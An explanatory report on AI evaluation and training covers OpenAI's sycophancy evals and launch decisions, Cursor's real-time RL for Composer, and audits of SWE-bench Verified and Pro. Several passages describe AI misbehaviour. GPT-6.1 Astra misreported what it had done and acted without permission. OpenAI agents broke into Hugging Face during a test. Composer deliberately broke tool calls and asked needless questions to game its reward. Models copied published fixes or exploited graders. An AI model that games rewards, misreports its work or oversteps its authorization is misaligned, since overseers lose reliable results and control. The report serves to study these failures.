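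OpenAI published the sycophancy eval in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). The company had scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

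The two measurements agree, and the second used conversations that OpenAI had not selected in advance. But OpenAI had trained the model against a sycophancy score, so a fall in that score could overstate the improvement. Adler had warned before GPT-5 that training might teach a model to avoid only obvious flattery. Some weak outside evidence of improvement comes from psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media. They found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, which is related to avoiding flattery but not the same thing, though it failed to pick up harmful patterns over long conversations.

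In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added test prompts on emotional reliance, which the release process had not covered in April. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a suite that tests how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole.

The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

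OpenAI's promise about blocking launches was tested in August 2026, when it updated ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, reports results from simulated conversations with users in distress. On self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop that tripled the share of unacceptable replies. OpenAI launched anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

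OpenAI had again given more weight to results from live users than to a warning from before the launch. It had better grounds for this than in April 2025, because the online experiments measured harmful replies rather than users' approval, and the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. But serious harms are rare, so a limited experiment could easily miss an increase.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

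In September 2026, OpenAI did block a launch. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters article on CNA, says the model sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

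GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and keeping it from giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. Astra got better at persisting but worse at staying within limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, so it is too early to blame the weighting of rewards.

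This is the best evidence that OpenAI kept its promise, because it stopped the launch of a more capable model over a behavioural fault. It is weaker evidence for the hardest part of the promise, which was to block a launch on testers' judgment even when the metrics look good, because Jain cited poor test results. OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny than in 2025, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that summer.

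OpenAI used that incident to write a new eval, which measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The eval is useful for testing later models, but OpenAI wrote it after the break-in, just as it added its sycophancy eval after the rollback.

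### Whether an eval would have caught it

Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, is sure that the company should have tested for sycophancy. The facts support him. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, a competitor had an eval for it, and four months later OpenAI could measure it well enough to use the score in training.

But Adler, posting as sjadler (2025), suggests in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that comparing such test results with the previous release's might have shown only a modest rise, because that release was flattering too. OpenAI would have needed a fixed limit and someone to enforce it. It already had evals for deception in April 2025 but mostly did not use them to block launches. If a sycophancy score had the same status, OpenAI could have set it aside in favor of the A/B test results, as it did with the testers' objections.

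Jessica doubts that any eval suite could be complete. Each new kind of feedback in training may require testers to examine all of the model's behaviour again, and people's views of what is appropriate change as they find new uses for it. OpenAI also accepts that its evals won't catch everything. This argument is right about faults in general, and it is a good reason to keep vibe checks and gradual releases, which can catch faults nobody predicted. But it is a weak excuse in this case, because people inside OpenAI had noticed something was wrong before the launch.

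A team can also turn a tester's unease into an eval before release. To test for flattery, it could show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. A few dozen plans would probably be enough to reveal a large difference, and writing them would have delayed the April update by days at most.

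## A coding assistant trained on its users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which can run on models from several companies or on Composer, a model Cursor trains itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer partly on users' reactions to its work. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings in a similar way, but Cursor can release a new version of Composer about every five hours.

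### The five-hour loop

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users, and its software records what they do with the results.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens (pieces of words) from these interactions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm works out a change to the model's weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its eval suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
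5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it.

Cursor has not published its reward formula, but *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how the company measures users' reactions in its A/B tests. One measure is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Another uses a language model to read the user's next message. If the user moves on to another feature, the agent probably did its job, and if the user pastes in an error report, it didn't. Cursor's training rewards probably use similar signals.

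Most of Composer's training still happens in simulated coding environments. These can closely copy a user's computer, but copying the user is much harder. Composer researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake and behave differently there. Training on real use avoids both problems.

The loop is fast because RL works best on answers from the current model. Reactions to last month's version would apply to answers that today's version might never give, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such old reactions increases the risk of over-optimization. Users' reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

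### CursorBench as a release gate

A release gate is an eval result that a new version must reach before users get it. Cursor's gate includes CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that Cursor traces finished code back to the request that produced it, then uses the request as the task and the code as the reference solution. Other agents grade the results, since a vague request can have many good solutions.

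According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The median description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts even though the second and third had succeeded. The agent has to find the cause from the code and logs that also contain unrelated warnings. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes another task that consists of an error report and the word "fix".

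Cursor built its own benchmark because it found that public benchmark scores were only loosely related to how useful a model was. Public tasks are mostly bug fixes or puzzles with detailed instructions, their graders mainly check whether the code works, and models may have seen the answers in training. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), a study of coding agents with real users, also found that its results differed substantially from benchmark results. Cursor adds smaller evals for code quality, ambiguous requests, interruptions, and whether the agent leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question.

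A gate like this can still miss a slow decline. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 releases a week. If each one lost 0.2 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks, the model would be nearly 7 points worse after a week. No comparison of consecutive versions would show the loss, because the standard error of the difference between two versions is 2 to 3 points. Comparing each new version with one from several weeks earlier would catch the decline. Jackson and colleagues mention only the risk that an update is worse than the previous version, and don't say whether Cursor also checks against older ones.

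### Results with users

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are respectable gains. For comparison, Cursor's *Improving agent with semantic search* (2025) reports an A/B test of a tool that lets the agent search code by meaning. The tool raised the share of code that users kept by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in large codebases, and removing it raised the number of requests that showed dissatisfaction by 2.2%.

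Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or a margin of error. If the reward used the same reactions as the test, the first two rows mostly show that training raised the numbers it was meant to raise. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness. A model could also improve all three rows by attempting less, since the edits it still made would be safer and its replies quicker. Composer learned to attempt less in two ways.

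### Broken tool calls

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and sometimes it writes an invalid call that the software can't run. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so those examples never received a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

With invented numbers, suppose a satisfied user is worth +1 and a dissatisfied one −1. If the chance of success is p, a real attempt earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average:

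| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

When a real attempt has less than a 50% chance of success, a broken call gets a higher reward on average. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, as in the last column, so that a real attempt never gets a lower average reward than a broken call.

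The model didn't need to understand any of this. A discarded example has no direct effect on the weights, but every penalised attempt at a hard task makes such attempts less probable. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so responses that training never penalises become more probable.

The average reward would have hidden the problem. Suppose half of all requests have a 90% chance of success and half have a 20% chance. If the model makes a real attempt at every request, the average reward is 0.1 and 55% of requests succeed. If it breaks its calls on all the hard requests, and those requests then fail, only the easy ones stay in the data. The average reward rises to 0.8 while the success rate falls to 45%.

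Jackson and colleagues don't say which measure revealed the trick. The obvious candidate is the rate of invalid calls. Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when a model's errors with a tool rise well above its usual level.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. At one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, and the model would have edited less and less if left unchecked.

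They don't explain the quirk. One reward that would have this effect gives 0 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user rejects, and 0 for a question. The right half of this table shows a possible repair, in which a kept edit earns +1 and a question costs 0.2:

| Chance the user keeps the edit | Edit, old reward | Ask, old reward | Edit, new reward | Ask, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
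| 95% | −0.05 | 0 | +0.90 | −0.20 |
| 60% | −0.40 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 30% | −0.70 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

Under the old reward, asking scores higher than editing even when the edit is almost certainly right. Under the new one, the model should edit when the chance that the edit is right is above 40% and ask when it is below. Cursor says only that it changed the reward function and that the behaviour became stable. Whatever the change was, someone had to decide how large the penalty for a needless question should be, and too large a penalty would bring back over-eager editing.

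Cursor caught this trick by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The eval for over-eager editing couldn't have caught it, because a model that rarely edits scores well on that eval. CursorBench probably would have caught it eventually, because a model that asks a question instead of editing the code leaves the task unsolved.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time RL, because the model can exploit a flaw at any stage between the user's reaction and the reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and react when it isn't, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it gives a better model "by definition", and that each attempted hack works as a bug report.

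That argument depends almost entirely on its condition, since a reward that captured what users want would make simulated training safe too. Composer's two tricks were possible because its reward did not capture what users want. Users whose requests ended in a broken call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding their reactions. Users who got a needless question could tell it was needless, but the reward didn't penalize the model for asking. Cursor's staff noticed the editing problem because they were tracking a metric that wasn't part of the reward.

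Still, live training rules out some kinds of cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which Cursor deletes a feature from a codebase and the model has to rebuild it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format, and recovered a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these tricks with monitoring agents. A user who asks for a new feature has no deleted copy of it, so the first trick would earn no reward in real use. Programmers can also run the code they receive, so their reactions are better evidence than a thumbs-up for advice.

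That advantage disappears when the harm comes later. At the time of the March post, users typically reacted within an hour of an edit. Here are two ways of fixing a bug, again with invented numbers:

| | Quick patch | Careful fix |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps it in the first hour | 90% | 85% |
| It causes a new bug within a month | 20% | 5% |
| Reward after one hour | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Value after a month, if a new bug cancels the benefit of a kept edit | 0.70 | 0.80 |

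Training on users' reactions in the first hour favours the quick patch, even when users are neither careless nor forgiving. Cursor could instead train on the Keep Rate after a month, but by then it might have released more than 140 newer versions, so the answers would be very old. The one-month Keep Rate would work better as an eval. Cursor could keep a small group of users on one version for a month and compare the Keep Rate of their code with everyone else's.

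Waiting doesn't help with harm that nobody notices. Code with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success at every interval. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages. They think this will make feedback rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. That seems right for faults that show in the result, but people who look only at the result will probably miss more of the faults in the code.

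### Cursor's later models

Almost all of this evidence comes from Cursor, which sells Composer. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, now belongs to SpaceX. Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard. Cursor does deserve credit for describing two failures that outsiders would probably never have identified.

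Composer 2, released in March 2026, scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Cursor's staff watched for odd habits during the model's simulated training and added rewards to correct them, for example when it began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments. They also stopped dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, because that gave tiny differences in style too much weight.

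Cursor used a more precise remedy for bad tool calls in Composer 2.5. In a task with hundreds of calls, one mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. Cursor still describes online RL as part of Composer's training, but the Composer 2.5 announcement has no A/B results like those for Composer 1.5.

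Some outside evidence suggests that Composer 2.5 is a good model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of coding tasks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. The three models ranked in the same order on CursorBench when the two rivals ran at their highest settings. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from users' reactions.

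Cursor keeps making CursorBench harder, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1, 56.1% on version 3.2, and 27.7% on version 4.0, which has longer tasks.

A private benchmark can leak too. The Composer 2 report said that using its own sessions for the benchmark let Cursor avoid contamination completely. A few months later, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier snapshot of the company's codebase had accidentally gone into the training data of Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceXAI. Cursor couldn't tell how much this had helped the model, so it left the CursorBench score out of the announcement.

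## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Cursor keeps its benchmark private, but most comparisons between coding models rely on public ones. From 2024 to early 2026 the standard one was SWE-bench Verified, followed for a few months by SWE-bench Pro. Both take their tasks from problems that programmers had already solved in open-source software. OpenAI recommended each and later withdrew its support.

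### How a fixed bug becomes a task

In open-source projects, users report problems publicly in "issues", and programmers answer with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that often include new tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned pairs of issues and pull requests from 12 Python projects into tasks. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It doesn't see the programmer's fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests.

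The grader runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the gold patch, and are meant to show that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that patch, so they show whether the agent has broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives examples of a good task and a bad one. In the good one, a user reports that a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test calls the function with that expression and checks the result, so any correct fix passes. In the bad one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn notices that an option called "copy" has no effect and asks whether they are missing something. The project's programmers decided to retire the option, and the test checks for a warning with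 the exact wording they chose while discussing the fix. An agent that reasonably made the option work instead would fail.

### Choosing the 500 tasks

To remove SWE-bench's bad tasks, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each. The developers rated from 0 to 3 how vague each task's description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid fixes. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all.

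That left about 540 tasks. To get to 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 would take more than an hour, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o's best score with open-source agent software was 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 16% on the original SWE-bench. Easier tasks explain only part of the increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as you'd expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

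### From test to target

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models, and scores on its successor, SWE-bench Pro, soon did too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.2-Codex with a score of 56.4% on SWE-bench Pro, the highest at the time.

An announced score depends on both the model and the software that runs it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, adopted Pro for its public dashboard and tested every model with the same simple command-line agent. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with this agent and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding agent, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the three figures were 38.3%, 50.7% and 54.4%. A difference of a few points between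 two companies' announcements is therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

Researchers also began building training tasks in the same form. The SWE-bench team released SWE-smith, a tool for training software agents, in May 2025. SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks made from issues and pull requests. Training on SWE-Gym rewards a model for passing hidden tests that programmers wrote for a different purpose, but it doesn't expose the model to the benchmark's answers, provided the two use different projects.

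### The audit of February 2026

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

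In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the fix. For example, a tool in the Python checker Pylint ignored type hints, which declare what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this created a function called get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name, even though the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can solve the problem and still fail because its function has a different name.

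In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for things the description didn't ask for. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three separate issues with a single function. The task describes only the last of the three, but its tests cover all of them, so models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the others. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

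The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. OpenAI didn't examine the other 362 tasks, which may also have faults.

### Answers the models had already seen

Contamination means that test tasks or their answers reach the model, for example during training. SWE-bench is very exposed to it because the projects, their fixes and the benchmark itself are all public.

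OpenAI first noticed contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples.

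This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't publish how many. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) is more cautious and finds that Verified is broadly susceptible to contamination but has fewer confirmed incidents. It also questions an earlier finding that models are unusually good at naming the right file to edit in Verified tasks. Developers had chosen those tasks for their clear descriptions, which could explain the result even if the models hadn't memorized anything. The impossible tasks are better evidence of memorization, because a clear description can't help a model pass a test that depends on something the description leaves out.

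OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro in the meantime. When OpenAI checked Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, made SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People wrote a specification for each task that listed its requirements and any new functions the tests would call. This should have prevented failures like the one in Pylint.

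The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI's researchers, working with AI agents that could run the code, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately, and this second review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation to use it.

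Some tests were again too strict, some descriptions left out things the tests required, and other descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. The fourth kind of fault was tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

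The engineers judged thin tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. About another 25% had other main faults, most of which can make correct answers fail. A model that failed all of those tasks would score at most 75%, but the best score was 80.3%, so the leading models must have passed some of them. They could have guessed the missing details, remembered them, or found them during the test.

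### Looking the answer up

In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor measured how often agents retrieve a known fix instead of working it out. An AI auditor read the records of all 731 attempts that Claude Opus 4.8 made on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting, without knowing which attempts had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts, usually from the public web and less often from the project's own stored history, which the test environment included.

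Cursor then sealed the harness by removing the history and blocking the internet, except for the sites that supply software packages. The scores on Pro fell:

| Model | Ordinary harness | Sealed harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |

Opus 4.8's successes that used a retrieved fix made up about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but sealing the harness lowered its score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks unaided. Dan, Da and colleagues, who later repaired Pro, report a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). One frontier model copied published solutions on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) once the team blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

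The gap was less than a point for the older Opus 4.6, and GPT models also generally had smaller gaps. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting lost 3.4 points in the sealed harness, while Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 and Opus 4.6 lost 0.3. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary harness but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress came from access to the answers.

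Jain concludes that newer, more capable models look up answers far more often. That may be true of the models in the study, but it does not always hold. With the internet open, Dan and colleagues saw the later Claude Opus 5 contact code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts. The two teams used different set-ups, and Jain notes that prompting a model to keep working without stopping made it try to look up answers more often. Some of the drop in the sealed harness might also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

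Cursor has a private benchmark to promote, but its study reflected worst on its own model, and others have seen the same behaviour. CAIS found it in its first runs and blocked it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports an example from Verified. VentureBeat describes an audit by Datacurve, which found that Claude models were reading solutions left in Pro's test environments.

A benchmark's harness can also have flaws unrelated to published answers. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to attack the scoring of eight agent benchmarks. It scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. The researchers blame poor isolation between the agent and the system that grades it. Because the agent was built to find such flaws, its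 results show that the scores could be faked but are not evidence that any company's published score was.

### Three errors with different effects

The audits found three errors that affect scores in different ways and would also do different damage if the same tests served as a reward:

| Error | Effect on the score | What it would teach as a reward |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reject a right answer | Too low | Guessing details that the description leaves out |
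| The model remembers the answer from training | Too high | Recalling old fixes |
| The model looks the answer up during the test | Too high | Searching for a published fix before trying to write one |

The errors can partly cancel out in an average, so a believable score doesn't mean a benchmark is sound. They can also combine. Suppose two models can each properly fix 90 bugs out of 100, but the tests for 16 of those 90 require a detail the description leaves out. If one model has never seen the projects, it scores 74. If the other remembers the missing detail in half of the 16 cases, it scores 82. The eight-point gap between them comes entirely from memory.

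Each error also needs its own fix. Better task descriptions and fairer tests keep correct answers from being rejected, but they don't stop a model from looking up the solution. A sealed harness stops lookups, but the model may still remember the solution from training. Only tasks whose solutions have never been public prevent that.

### The same tests as a reward

GRPO training on a task whose tests reject every reasonable fix teaches the model nothing, because every attempt scores zero. A task whose tests reject most correct fixes but accept a few is more harmful, because the model learns whatever distinguishes the accepted fixes from the rejected ones.

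Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how common this is in SWE-Gym. They had Claude and GPT models read every fail-to-pass check and flag those that might reject a correct fix. An agent then wrote a reasonable alternative fix, and the task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected it. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) were faulty, close to the 61.1% that developers had flagged in the original SWE-bench. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged checks without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with 33 of the verdicts, so some are probably too harsh.

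One task asks the agent to mark a feature of the data library pandas as due for removal, and the hidden test requires the exact text of the project's warning. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two matched the project's sentence and passed, while four failed only because their wording differed, so training pushed the model towards the project's phrasing and away from four equally good fixes. In another task, 30 of 40 attempts did what the issue asked but earned no reward, and the only attempt that earned one had also added something nobody had requested.

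Many developers assume that tasks the model never solves are too hard, and drop them. In the 512 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74% of the never-solved tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. But the never-solved tasks do little harm, because nearly all attempts at them get the same score. Dropping them leaves in place all the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, which supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts it learned from.

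To see how much this matters, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on several sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. They measured it on 397 tasks from Verified and on the repaired version of Pro:

| Training tasks | Verified | Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
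| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gave modestly larger gains than training on the original ones, by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks. The gains of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. Training on the set with never-solved tasks replaced produced the highest training reward, but on average it gave no better results on the held-out tasks than training on the original set.

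Tests can also accept wrong fixes, and about a quarter of the passing fixes on the audited tasks were wrong. The extra tests caught a quarter of these but made no detectable difference to the final scores. Weak tests also did little measurable harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. An additional explanation here is that Verified and Pro V2 use the same kind of tests, which also accept wrong fixes, so a model that had learned to write fewer of them might not score any higher.

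Nobody has run a comparable experiment on remembered or looked-up answers, but a hypothetical example shows how training could reward them. If two of eight attempts look up the fix and pass, and one of the other six passes honestly, passing attempts have an advantage of +1.29 and failing ones −0.77. The lookups average +1.29 and the honest attempts −0.43, so training would strongly favour looking things up, even though some honest attempts succeed. Cursor had a small version of this problem when Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function from a leftover file. A programmer who finds a published fix for a bug should usually use it, but most of the bugs that users bring to an agent don't have one.

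### Repairing Pro

Dan and colleagues at the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version of Pro in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. These 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. About half of them had faults only in the grading files or the test environment, such as scripts that ran far too many tests. Another 212, or 29% of the benchmark, had faults in the description or the tests. That is almost exactly OpenAI's figure, though the two teams defined faults slightly differently.

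Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the repairs. They corrected descriptions to match the tests and discarded tasks where the tests were wrong. Before a repair to a flagged task went in, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the new description alone. In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test expected each name without its ".app" ending, but the description didn't mention this, and no system had solved the task. Once the description included the requirement, all five systems tested on the task solved it. The new harness also cuts off the internet while the agent works and grades the finished code in a fresh copy of the environment.

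Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest system in the comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. On the 51 hardest tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Dan and colleagues accept that the full set can no longer rank the best models. They recommend it for comparing cheaper models and as a regression test in which any failure is worth investigating. They acknowledge that the fixes were public before any of these models existed, so the scores may still partly reflect memorization.

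### The replacements

Newer benchmarks mostly use tasks that people write from scratch. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 such tasks, set in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the solutions are never added to the projects, the graders check what the code does and not how the agent wrote it, and agents have no internet access. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported scores of 74.1% on DeepSWE and 57.9% on a new version of Terminal-Bench, according to InfoQ (2026).

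Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026, before OpenAI's audit, because models were copying solutions. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE. According to The Decoder, the change raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Anyone using the index to choose between the two would have picked a different one a few weeks later, though neither product had changed.

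DeepSWE lasted about four months in the index. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that FrontierCode replaced it in October, and a second version of FrontierCode followed in November. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, makes FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The benchmark tests whether a maintainer would accept a change into the project. A change fails if it misses any essential requirement, and otherwise earns a quality score. Each task's writer must also try to pass it with a deliberately wrong solution, and write a valid solution that differs from the official one to see whether the grader accepts it. When FrontierCode was released in June, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%.

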